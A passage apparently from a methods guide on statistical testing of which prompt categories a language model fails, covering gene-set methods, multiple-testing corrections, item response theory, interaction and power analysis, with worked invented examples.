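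In the Spanish example, marking only Spanish as active fits best, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7. Marking medical as active too would imply that medical prompts in other languages fail as often as Spanish ones, which they don't. Even with the best-fitting α and β in each case, the results are more than ten million times as likely with only Spanish active as with both categories active.

Many categories produce too many combinations to check them all. The software takes a long random walk through the combinations, switching one category on or off or swapping two at each step, and visits the more probable combinations more often. The share of steps in which a category is active estimates its probability of being active. The method doesn't correct separately for multiple tests, because it considers all the categories together.

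Bauer and colleagues reported up to 95% precision at 20% recall on simulated data with moderate noise, about ten times the precision of testing categories one by one. Ramlow, Scholtes and colleagues (2026), in *Ontologizer 3*, describe an updated version that estimates p, α and β on a continuous scale instead of choosing from a few fixed values. They simulated lists of human genes by choosing Gene Ontology terms, adding a fraction of each term's genes until each list had about 500 genes, and then mixing in unrelated genes. Both MGSA and separate Fisher's tests found most of the chosen terms, but precision was typically above 80% for MGSA and below 10% for Fisher's tests.

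The gap is probably smaller on real data. Ramlow and colleagues point out that their simulation resembles MGSA's assumptions, which may favor MGSA. Most of the "false" findings from Fisher's test are also probably related to a chosen term, so they are more redundant than wrong.

Two of MGSA's assumptions fit evaluations badly. It has a single β, so it assumes the model fails every weak category at about the same rate, even if the real rates are 24% for one and 40% for another. It also assumes that a prompt in two active categories is no more likely to fail than a prompt in one. If Spanish and medicine were both real weaknesses, medical prompts in Spanish would probably fail more often than prompts with only one of those weaknesses. Logistic regression allows for this and seems the better default with a few dozen categories, while MGSA makes more sense for hundreds of overlapping tags.

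### Filters applied after testing

A cheaper approach is to run the ordinary tests and then delete significant categories that look redundant. The software package XGR, which Fang, Knezevic and colleagues (2016) describe in *XGR software for enhanced interpretation of genomic summary data*, does this for categories without a hierarchy. It compares each significant category with a more significant one and deletes the weaker if two conditions hold:

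- more than 90% of the weaker category's listed genes are also in the stronger one
- more than 50% of the stronger category's listed genes are also in the weaker one.

Fang and colleagues chose both thresholds by trying different values, and users can change them.

The rule would keep the false medical finding. Spanish is the more significant category, but only 60 of the 80 medical failures (75%) are in Spanish, too few to meet the first threshold. Lowering that threshold to 70% wouldn't remove medical, because those 60 failures are exactly half of the 120 Spanish failures and the second condition requires more than half. The analyst would have to lower both thresholds, and tuning them to each case defeats the purpose of having a rule.

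Like GO Trimming, the filter compares only the failures, so it can't show which of two overlapping categories is responsible. To find out, the analyst has to look at the medical prompts in other languages, including the 180 that the model passes.

### When two labels interact

The model might also do worse on Spanish medical prompts than its separate weaknesses on Spanish and medical prompts would predict. To detect this interaction, an analyst first has to decide what failure rate two separate weaknesses would produce together. Suppose the model fails 10% of prompts with neither label, 30% of those that are only Spanish, 20% of those that are only medical and 40% of those that are both. The failure rate for prompts with both labels is higher than for those with either label alone, but it equals the base rate of 10% plus 20 points for Spanish and 10 for medicine.

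*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) argues that many audits of bias in language models make this mistake. The paper studies how models describe people with several identities. Under a common rule, an audit reports a combination, such as "Muslim woman", if the model's answers about it are further from the average than its answers about either identity alone. Two ordinary biases, one for each identity, can add together and satisfy this rule.

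Their own method, ADDIS, fits a regression that gives every identity its own effect, with no interactions, and predicts the answers for each combination by adding those effects. A combination's score is the distance between its actual average answers and that prediction. To see how large a distance chance can produce, ADDIS keeps each person's predicted answers, randomly flips the sign of the difference between the actual and predicted answers, and recomputes all the scores. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how far combinations stray from the prediction when every identity has its full effect but no two interact. Shuffling the identities among the people instead would also remove the separate effects, so nearly any combination with two real effects would look unusual.

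To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the separate effects and removing all interactions. Each dataset had 738 combinations to test. The common rule with shuffled identities reported an average of 66.1 false combinations per dataset, and at least one in every dataset. ADDIS reported an average of 0.09. When they added interactions of known size, ADDIS found 84% of them and the common rule found 32%, even with the better null.

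Part of that last difference won't carry over to evaluations. The answers covered nine traits, and the common rule mostly missed interactions that changed different traits than the separate effects did. A failure rate is a single outcome, so the rule can't miss interactions that way, but it can still miss one when one label raises the failure rate and the other lowers it.

Other published methods did well or badly depending on whether the answers were continuous or rounded to whole numbers, as real questionnaire answers are:

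| Method | Datasets with any finding, continuous answers | Datasets with any finding, rounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 20.0% |
| Regression on each question, robust standard errors | 9.3% | 99.3% |
| Regression on each question, classical standard errors | 36.0% | 100% |
| MAIHDA (a random effect for each combination) | not run | 96.7% |
| PERMANOVA (one test for each pair of attributes) | not run | 73.3% |

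These datasets contain no planted interactions, and ADDIS's target error rate is 5%. Rounding answers to whole numbers creates small interactions, because answers that would add up on a continuous scale no longer do. This is a concern for evaluators, since pass/fail marking rounds every answer to one of two values. Changing the scale can also create an interaction. The failure rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40% add up in percentage points, but a logistic regression adds log-odds and would predict 49% for the combination, not 40%. The same results show no interaction in percentage points but a negative one in log-odds, so a report should name the scale.

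On real answers from 13 open models, ADDIS flagged an average of 3.0% of the combinations, and the common rule flagged 7.1%. Only about nine combinations per model were flagged by both. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest pairing in every model. However, only about half of all flagged combinations appeared again in a fresh sample, and rewording the prompts sometimes changed the direction of an effect.

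The follow-up experiment may be the most useful part for evaluators. Rahul and colleagues made four versions of each description, changing only two labels. In 12 of the 13 models, this revealed an interaction between caste and class that the main test had too little data to detect. An evaluator could likewise translate medical and non-medical prompts into Spanish and check whether translation raises the failure rate more for the medical ones.

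### Prompt length and the correction for gene length

Difficulty can act like another overlapping, unlabelled category. If arithmetic prompts tend to be long and the model often fails long prompts, arithmetic will look like a weakness for the same reason medicine did.

Biologists met a version of this problem when they began to measure gene activity by sequencing RNA. The method counts fragments of RNA from each gene, and a long gene yields more fragments than a short one with the same activity. More fragments make a change easier to detect, so long genes are more likely to get on the list, and so are categories full of them. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, introduced a correction called GOseq:

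1. Make the gene list in the usual way.
2. Fit a smooth curve that shows how the chance of being on the list rises with gene length.
3. Draw random lists in which each gene's chance of selection follows that curve, and compare each category's count with its counts in those lists.

Step 3 is slow, so the software can replace the random lists with a formula, the Wallenius distribution, which extends the hypergeometric distribution to cases where items inside and outside the category have different chances of selection.

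On data from prostate cancer cells, the correction replaced eight of the top 25 categories. "Zinc ion binding" fell from 13th to 145th place, while "translational elongation", whose genes are short, rose from 92nd to 8th. To check whether the new results were better, Young and colleagues compared liver and kidney samples that had been measured with both sequencing and microarrays, which have no length bias. GOseq's results matched the microarray results more closely than the standard test's did, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.067, so the evidence is only suggestive.

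Long prompts seem to be harder. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) measured the failure rates of five models and found an average slope of 0.118 for the logarithm of the word count, so doubling a prompt's length adds about eight percentage points to the failure rate. The paper concludes that length affects the models to much the same degree. But its estimate of the variation between models implies that their slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.08, which isn't small compared with the average.

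Matching on length works like splitting by language. Suppose 600 prompts in the first invented evaluation are long and fail at 29%, while the other 1,400 fail at 9%. If 150 of the 200 arithmetic prompts are long, length alone predicts 43.5 + 4.5 = 48 arithmetic failures, the number observed. Unit conversion would still stand out, because even if all 80 of its prompts were long, length would predict only 23 failures, compared with the 32 observed. With pass/fail results, adding length to the logistic regression serves much the same purpose as GOseq's curve.

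GOseq corrects a measurement error, since a long gene is easier to detect but not necessarily more affected by the disease. The analogy to prompts is limited because a model that fails a long prompt has really failed it. After the correction, the test measures whether the model fails arithmetic prompts more often than other prompts of the same length, which may not be what the evaluator wants to know. If a model fails questions about contracts because contracts are long, its users still get wrong answers about contracts. Young and colleagues faced a similar choice about whether to correct for gene activity, which also affects the number of fragments, and left it to the user because it depends on the question being asked.

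### Estimating difficulty from other models

Length is only one cause of difficulty. A more general measure is how often other models fail the prompt. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) uses this share directly and compares models within bands of similar difficulty. But the share depends on which models happen to be in the comparison. Item response theory, which comes from the analysis of school and psychological tests, tries to separate the two. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

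log(odds that model m passes prompt i) = θₘ − bᵢ

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 passes a prompt of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time and a prompt of difficulty 2 half the time. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulties this way from the answers of many language models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, does the same with 12 models. Its questions that depend on an unstated prerequisite, or on a plan that doesn't suit the surroundings, were harder on average than those about broken rules or physical limits, even after accounting for the models' abilities.

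An evaluator can use the difficulties to predict how many prompts in a category a model of the same overall ability would fail. The reference models should not include the one under test, or its own failures will raise the prediction. This table uses invented predictions:

| Category | Failures | Fold enrichment | Failures predicted for a comparable model | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
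| Arithmetic | 48 of 200 | 1.6 | 47 | 1.0 |
| Legal terms | 12 of 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.4 |

The model often fails arithmetic prompts, but so would any model of its ability. It fails prompts about legal terms less often than it fails prompts overall, but more than twice as often as comparable models do (p is about 0.004 if the prompts are independent). Someone writing a warning for users needs the model's own failure rates, since a wrong answer is just as harmful when other models would also have given it. The comparison with other models is what someone needs to look for a gap in this model's training data or to choose between two models.

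The choice of reference models affects the result. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, the weaker open models failed largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like any other model's. Difficulties estimated from weak models may therefore be a poor guide to what a strong model should find hard. The result also depends on which model wrote the prompts. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) sorts skills into those that are hard for every model and those that are hard only for some. Recognising parts of a user interface was hard only for some models when a small model wrote the questions, but hard for every model when a larger model wrote them. One of the tested models failed 23.5% of the small model's questions and 50.0% of the larger model's.

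Translating a prompt may also change its difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, assumes that a question is equally hard in every language and attributes any remaining difference to the model's ability in that language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. On average, 48.3% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MGSM and 31.8% of the questions in MMLU had a significantly different relative difficulty in another language than in English. Averages over many questions may still be reliable, but applying English difficulties to a small category of Spanish prompts would be risky.

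### When equally able models fail different prompts

The Rasch model assumes that a more able model is more likely to pass every prompt. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It places 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on a shared map and subtracts the distance between a model and a question from the log-odds of a correct answer. Two models with the same overall score can therefore be close to different questions.

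On several tasks, the questions clustered on the map by their correct answer. In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, although the data record only whether an answer was correct. In a category test, both models would appear weak at logic because each failed about half of the task. An evaluator should therefore treat the correct answer as one more overlapping category and include it in the regression.

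Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gains or loses from these tendencies. Two models' totals differed by only 14 questions, but removing the estimated effect moved one from 396th to 814th place and the other from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate experiment, they ranked models by the letter of the chosen option and again by the text of the options. Adjusting for the letters lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

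Psychologists have long compared people of equal ability to test whether a question is unfairly hard for one group, an effect called differential item functioning. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They sorted models into three bands by their estimated tendency to refuse, then used the Mantel–Haenszel test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band. To set the cut-off, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the developers.

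When Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single score for all of HarmBench, the test flagged 13 of 398 prompts. HarmBench sorts its prompts into direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When they matched models separately within each of these types, only one flag remained. So on most of the flagged prompts, the developers' models differed about as much as they did on other prompts of the same type.

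The developers' models may still differ. If one developer's models were worse at refusing copyright requests, matching on the copyright score would compare only models that are equally bad at it, and the difference would disappear. Stewart and colleagues say that their results can't rule this out. Matching within a category is the right way to find odd prompts inside it, but testing whether the category itself is unusually hard for one model or developer requires matching models on the prompts outside it.

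## Testing many categories at once

An evaluation that takes its skill tags from a language model can easily have 200 categories. Testing each at a cut-off of 0.05 would give about ten false findings, as in the yeast study. If the model being tested has five real weaknesses and the tests detect them all, the results would include about 15 categories, two thirds of them false.

### Three corrections and what they assume

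Holm's procedure limits the familywise error rate, the chance of reporting even one false category. With m tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports the categories before it. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, so it never yields more categories than Holm's procedure.

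The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the m categories by p-value, smallest first, and gives the category at rank i a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. It reports the last category whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with every category before it. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) works the same way but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten categories and 5.88 for 200.

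Suppose an analyst tests ten categories in the invented evaluation, and these are the six smallest p-values:

| Rank | Category | p-value | Holm limit | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit conversion | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | Arithmetic | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | Negation | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | Tables | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
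| 5 | Dates | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | Poetry | 0.09 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

Holm's procedure reports three categories, BH reports five, and BY reports two. The p-value for "tables" is above its BH limit, but BH still reports the category because the p-value for "dates" is within its own limit. If the p-value for "dates" had been 0.026, BH would have reported neither.

Holm's procedure is valid however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that BH is valid for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a low p-value in one category must not make low p-values in the others less likely. For normally distributed z-scores, this means that no two scores may be negatively correlated, according to *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

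Overlapping categories usually meet this condition. If failures fell on prompts at random, the failure counts for arithmetic and unit conversion would have a correlation of 0.61, because the two categories share 80 prompts. Categories with no prompts in common don't meet it. Fisher's test fixes the total at 300 failures, so more failures in one category leave fewer for the rest, and two such categories of 200 prompts each have a correlation of −0.11. The proof for BH therefore doesn't strictly cover an ordinary evaluation.

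BY allows any dependence between tests, but *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* (2019) calls it very conservative in most settings. BH tends to control the false discovery rate even outside the conditions of its proof, as Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018) note in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*. BH seems the best default for a list of categories to investigate, while Holm's procedure suits a public claim about a particular weakness. None of the three can correct p-values that are too small because related prompts fail together.

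The false discovery rate is also an average over many possible evaluations. When categories overlap heavily, chance failures on one group of prompts can make a dozen categories significant at once, so a few evaluations may produce many false findings while most produce none.

### Which tests to count

The number m has to include every test that could have produced a finding. *Analyses Using Disease Ontologies* explains that the biologist doesn't choose one term in advance, so each term tested is another opportunity for a low p-value. An evaluator who groups the prompts by subject, then by skill, then by language has to count the tests from all three groupings, even if only the skills produce anything worth reporting. Using a second pass/fail cut-off adds tests too. Testing thirty categories on ten models counts as 300 tests if the report picks out the most striking results from any of the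 models.

The analyst can leave out categories for reasons unrelated to the results. Katsevich and colleagues looked for diseases linked to a genetic variant in the health records of 502,616 people. They first dropped every disease with fewer than 50 cases, which left 3,265. This needed no correction, because they did not look at who carried the variant. An evaluator can similarly drop categories with fewer than 15 prompts, but should not drop those with fewer than three failures, because the number of failures is part of the result.

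Adding categories makes each finding harder to confirm. If the list above came from 200 tests instead of ten, Holm's limit at the second rank would be 0.00025, and arithmetic's p-value of 0.00027 would be just above it. Arithmetic would still pass under BH, where the limit at that rank would be 0.0005.

Sometimes no category remains significant after correction. In *Gene set analysis methods applied to chicken microarray expression data*, most methods had no significant terms after a false discovery rate correction, and many of the corrected p-values were close to one. The researchers then compared the methods on uncorrected p-values, which is reasonable for comparing rankings because the correction rarely changes the order. But an evaluator who finds no significant categories after correction has no evidence that any particular category is a weakness.

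### Pruning the list after correction

Many analysts correct the p-values and then remove redundant categories, for example with GO Trimming or the XGR filter. This can break BH's guarantee on the expected share of false findings. Suppose BH reports ten categories, nine of them true and one false. If the nine are all broader or narrower versions of the same weakness and the analyst keeps only the narrowest, two categories remain and one of them is false. Pruning has raised the share of false findings from 10% to 50%, even though the pruning rule doesn't depend on which findings are true.

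Katsevich and colleagues show the same effect on a small tree of categories, where keeping only the lowest significant categories raises the share of findings that are false from 1/6 to 1/3. Narrow categories are more often false findings in this example because a broad category counts as a true finding if anything inside it is affected. In their simulations on the Gene Ontology and on a tree of diseases, filtering raised the false discovery rate of BH above its target.

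Their repair, Focused BH, applies the filter before it settles on a p-value limit:

1. For each p-value t in the list, collect every category with a p-value of t or less.
2. Apply the filter to that collection and count the categories that remain.
3. Estimate the false share as m × t divided by that count.
4. Choose the largest t with an estimate no higher than the target, and report the filtered collection.

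In step 3, ordinary BH uses the count before filtering. In the worked list, suppose the filter removes arithmetic whenever unit conversion is significant. At t = 0.024, five categories pass and four survive the filter, so the estimate is 10 × 0.024/4 = 0.06, which is too high. At t = 0.021, the estimate is 0.07. At t = 0.006, three pass and two survive, so the estimate is 0.03, which is low enough for Focused BH to report unit conversion and negation. BH followed by the same filter would also have reported tables and dates.

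The analyst must choose the filter in advance. For positively dependent tests, the proof also requires that lower p-values never reduce the number of categories that survive the filter. Keeping only the most specific significant categories meets this requirement when the categories form a tree, but not when a category can have several parents. If two parents are on the list and their shared child becomes significant, the child replaces both and the count falls. When categories can have several parents, the proof therefore needs independent tests.

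On breast cancer data with 14,016 Gene Ontology terms and a target false discovery rate of 10%, BH found 122 terms, and 23 remained after a filter that merges terms with similar meanings. Focused BH found 83, of which 15 remained, but nobody knows how many of the eight lost terms were truly enriched.

Holm's procedure needs no adjustment for filtering, because if the original list contains no false findings, no part of it can contain one. On the same data, though, it left only eight terms after filtering. Another option is to choose one level of the hierarchy in advance and test only that level. This makes pruning unnecessary but can lose a lot of power if the weakness is at a different level.

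### Procedures that follow the hierarchy

Other methods start at the top of the hierarchy and test narrower categories only where the broader ones are significant. *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) applies BH to the top categories, then to the children of each significant one, and so on down. For independent tests, the false discovery rate among the lowest significant categories is at most about 2 × D × q, where D is the number of levels and q is the level of each BH step. With three levels and a target of 5%, q is 0.0083.

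This works well when the findings are concentrated in a few branches and badly when they are scattered. In the search for diseases linked to the genetic variant, Yekutieli's procedure found one and Focused BH found 24.

The procedure could also miss the clearest result in the invented evaluation, the weakness in unit conversion, which has a p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Mathematics, the broadest category above unit conversion, has a p-value of 0.03 because its other 520 prompts dilute that weakness. This is above the threshold of 0.0083, so the procedure would stop at mathematics and never test unit conversion.

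The independence assumption is also a problem, because every failure in a child category also counts in its parent. The parent-child test comes closer to meeting the assumption because it takes the parent's number of failures as given. Lynch and Guo (2016) later developed procedures for positive dependence and for dependence within blocks, and some of these can be more powerful than Yekutieli's.

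In Goeman and Mansmann's focus level method (2008), the analyst picks a level of the hierarchy that is neither too broad nor too narrow, and the method applies Holm's procedure there. It then tests the categories below the significant ones and automatically declares every category above them significant. The method limits the familywise error rate, but the original version is slow. Ramdas and colleagues needed about four minutes to run it on 307 terms, compared with about one second for the shortcut that Saunders, Stevens and Isom introduced in *A shortcut for multiple testing on the directed acyclic graph of gene ontology* (2014).

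The automatic step from a category up to its parents is valid only for self-contained hypotheses. If some unit conversion prompts have changed between two models, then some arithmetic prompts have changed too. But unit conversion can fail more often than other prompts without arithmetic as a whole doing so. With a competitive test on one model, such as Fisher's, the focus level method would therefore report parents that have no excess of failures.

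DAGGER, by Ramdas and colleagues, goes from the top down and allows several parents. It tests a category only if all of its parents are significant, and the limit is:

α × (ℓ/L) × (m + r + R − 1)/m

In this formula, α is the target false discovery rate, ℓ is the number of lowest-level categories in the branch, L is the number in the whole hierarchy, and m is now the number of categories at all levels of the branch. R is the number of findings at higher levels, and r is the number at the current level. When a category has several parents, each parent gets an equal share of its counts.

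For example, take four subjects with five skills each and a target false discovery rate of 5%. If one subject is significant, a single skill within it needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × (1/20) × 2 = 0.005. In an ordinary BH analysis of all 24 categories, the second finding would need a p-value of at most 0.0042. Each finding near the top of the hierarchy therefore slightly raises the p-value threshold for the tests below it. Without a hierarchy, DAGGER is the same as BH. A stricter version of DAGGER, like BY, is valid under any dependence between the tests.

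DAGGER is fast (0.02 seconds for the 307 terms) and can save money when each test requires new data, because the analyst doesn't need to collect data for branches that DAGGER rules out. For an evaluation that has already run, the rule about parents is a drawback. If unit conversion belongs to both "arithmetic" and "physical quantities", DAGGER can report it only if the model is significantly weak at both. An evaluator with a few dozen categories and one model is probably better off with BH, or with Focused BH if the list needs pruning.

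### Corrections in tools that search for weak subgroups

*Slice Finder*, a tool for tabular data, helped bring these corrections into model testing. It searches combinations of properties, such as occupation and education, for groups on which a model does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) compared three corrections on a model that predicts income from census data. Bonferroni was conservative, while BH and alpha-investing had more power.

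Alpha-investing starts with an error budget, draws on it for each test and adds to it with each finding. Unlike BH, it doesn't require the number of tests to be set in advance, so a user can keep exploring. Its results depend on the order of the tests. Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest groups first and uses the whole available budget on each test, which works if the real problems come early. Alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two methods in the comparison, but its flexibility is unnecessary when the categories are fixed.

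In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) divide each dataset into four equal parts, so that they train the model, search for weak subgroups, test them and evaluate the result on separate data. In the test part, they compare each candidate subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. The p-value is the share of these subsets on which the model does at least as badly, and they use BY to correct for the number of candidates. With one common performance measure, 99 of 100 candidates remained significant after correction on a dataset of 199,523 records, 22 of 100 on one of 45,211, and none of 41 on one of 690.

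A thousand random subsets are too few for such a strict correction. If no random subset is as bad as the candidate, SubROC records a p-value of zero, which passes any limit. The usual formula counts the observed result as one more subset, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001. With 100 candidates, BY could report any only if at least 11 of them reached that minimum. Under another performance measure, SubROC reported two of 100 candidates on the dataset of 45,211 records, and the usual formula would have ruled out both. An evaluator who corrects for hundreds of categories needs tens of thousands of random subsets, or an exact test.

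Holm's procedure is stricter than necessary when categories overlap, because 200 overlapping tests give fewer independent chances of a fluke than 200 separate ones. *ATHOS* (Wang, 2026) measures the difference in clinical trials, where researchers look for groups of patients who benefit from a treatment. In one HIV trial with 221 overlapping subgroups, Holm's procedure requires a z-score of 3.69 for the first finding. Accounting for the overlap lowers this to 3.48, the threshold for about 100 independent tests.

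To find that lower limit, the analyst repeatedly reassigns the treatment at random and each time records the highest score in any subgroup. A second method, the bootstrap, keeps the original treatments and gives the patients random weights. ATHOS confirms a subgroup only if it passes under both methods. In simulated trials of 200 patients with 1,497 subgroups and no treatment effect, the bootstrap alone falsely confirmed a subgroup in 40% of trials and ATHOS did so in 2.6%, close to its target of 2.5%.

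In two comparisons from the HIV trial, ATHOS confirmed 188 and 73 subgroups, while Holm's procedure confirmed 179 and 62. The gain is larger when the overlap is extreme. In a simulation of 50 subgroups so similar that they were equivalent to 12 independent tests, ATHOS found the one real effect 50% of the time, compared with 33% for Holm's procedure. Nearly synonymous skill tags could overlap this much.

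An evaluation of one model has no treatment to reassign, but the analyst can repeatedly shuffle the failures among the prompts and record the smallest p-value across all categories after each shuffle. A category is then significant if its original p-value is below the 5th percentile of these minimums. This threshold accounts for the overlap between categories but, like any method that shuffles prompts, ignores the correlation between prompts.

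### How many prompts a category needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a weakness of a given size. The number of prompts that a category needs is approximately:

K = (z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The base failure rate is p₀ and the category's true failure rate is p₁. For a one-sided test at 0.05, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. To detect a failure rate of 30% against a base of 15%, the numerator of the sample-size formula is (1.645 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.458)² = 0.947, and dividing by 0.15² gives about 42 prompts in the category. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 categories, z_α rises to 3.48 and the number of prompts required rises to about 118.

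| Failure rate in the category and overall | One test | 30 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 42 | 91 | 118 |
| 20% and 15% | 340 | 770 | 1,000 |
| 4% and 2% | 390 | 830 | 1,060 |

Correcting for 200 tests instead of 30 raises the number of prompts needed per category by less than a third. The size of the gap to be detected matters much more, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed. A developer who wants to detect smaller weaknesses should therefore write more prompts for each category before worrying about the number of categories.

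The last row is typical of a benchmark that strong models have nearly solved. As in the first row, the model fails twice as often in the category as overall, but the category would need about 1,060 prompts, nearly twice the 544 in all of Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*. All these figures assume independent prompts. With a variance inflation factor of 1.6, the requirement of 118 prompts rises to about 190.

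A test with low power also exaggerates the weaknesses it finds. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 30% in a category with only 40 prompts. After correction for 200 tests, the category needs at least 16 failures (40%) to be significant. This will happen about 11% of the time, and the observed failure rate will then be at least ten percentage points too high. The evaluator can get a fairer estimate by testing the model on new prompts from the category.

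### Why large categories get the smallest p-values

*FreaAI*, another tool that searches for weak subgroups, uses the hypergeometric test. Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, applied it to a model that predicts income with 85.2% accuracy on 14,653 test records. Two of the groups it found show how much size affects the p-value:

| Group | Records | Error rate | Extra errors | p-value |
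|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 20.3% | about 470 | 10⁻¹¹³ |
| Capital gain of 3,942 to 4,934 | 122 | 31.2% | about 20 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The extra errors are those beyond the number expected at the overall error rate of 14.8%. The model does much worse on the second group, but the first group's p-value is more than a hundred orders of magnitude lower because the first group is larger, and chance variation in an error rate shrinks as a group grows.

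Ackerman and colleagues consider this an advantage, since large groups tend to point to more fundamental problems. That makes sense for a developer who wants to remove as many errors as possible, although counting the extra errors in each group measures this more directly. For a person in the second group, the error rate matters more. The 95% interval for that group's error rate is about 24% to 40%, compared with 19% to 21% for the first group. Reporting these intervals shows readers that the smaller group's error rate is both higher and less certain. Slice Finder similarly requires each group to pass both a significance test and a minimum effect size.

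The p-values are also too low because FreaAI searches for groups with unusually low accuracy and then tests them on the same records, without correcting for multiple tests. Ackerman and colleagues left that correction to future work. One of FreaAI's two search methods proposed 108 groups on this dataset, and 107 of them passed the test. The age group would remain significant after almost any correction, but some of the weaker findings might not.

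### Checking the whole analysis with shuffled labels

An evaluator can check the error rate of a complete analysis by running it on data with no real weaknesses. The evaluator shuffles the 300 failures among the 2,000 prompts, repeats every step, including any choice of cut-off, correction and filter, and counts how often the analysis reports any category. Every finding on shuffled data is false, so an analysis with a 5% target should report a category in at most about 5% of shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, this estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the rate is 20%, the analyst may have undercounted the tests or used software that handles ties badly.

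An analysis can pass this check and still give wrong results on the real data. Shuffling breaks the correlation between failures on related prompts, so the check can't detect false findings caused by that correlation. Shuffling also removes the model's real weaknesses, which can themselves cause false findings. In the Spanish example, the medical category had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ only because half of its prompts were in Spanish. After shuffling, Spanish prompts would no longer tend to fail more often, so medical prompts would look no worse than others and the analysis would pass.

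Wang describes a similar limit in clinical trials. Randomly reassigning the treatment gives exact error rates if the treatment has no effect on anyone in the subgroup. But the average effect can also be zero because the treatment helps some patients and harms others. In one such example with 50 subgroups and unequal treatment groups, the chance of a false claim was 6.4% instead of the intended 2.5%.

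Shuffling also doesn't measure power, because an analysis that never reports anything would pass. To measure power, the evaluator has to plant a weakness and see whether the analysis finds it. Siegl and colleagues did this by reversing the model's predictions for a subgroup of 54 records. With one of their three performance measures, SubROC ranked groups that closely matched the planted one at the top of its list. With the other two, the ten groups it returned overlapped the planted group only slightly or not at all.

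## What category-level tests have found in real evaluations

No published study seems to have run GSEA on the prompts a language model fails. Researchers have run it on tokens and genes to interpret features inside models, and several recent papers apply parts of the wider method to real evaluations. None of them combines a full set of categories fixed in advance, a comparison of each category with the other prompts, a correction for the number of tests, and a check of the findings on new prompts.

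*EvalTree* tests every category in a tree of skills against a fixed standard. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) scores models on thousands of concepts taken from sparse autoencoders. *FailureScope* groups prompts by which models fail them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) looks for school subjects and skills with high failure rates, while *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for single numbers in a prompt that trigger failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses Fisher's test on a group of prompts that all mention keys.

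| Study | Null hypothesis for a category | Correction for many tests | Check on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvalTree* | Self-contained: accuracy is no lower than a chosen threshold | None | Yes, including other benchmarks |
| Bohacek and colleagues | None | None | No, only random subsets of the same prompts |
| *FailureScope* | None for single categories | None | No, but on models left out of the grouping |
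| Stringham and colleagues | None: a cut-off on the observed failure rate | None | No |
| Kim and colleagues | None: a distance from an even spread | None | Hardly needed, as they ran every input in each template's set |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Competitive: failure is unrelated to the object mentioned | Holm, but only for the model's internal features | Yes, on freshly generated prompts |

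### A test at every node of a tree

*EvalTree* builds its categories in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each prompt with its reference solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
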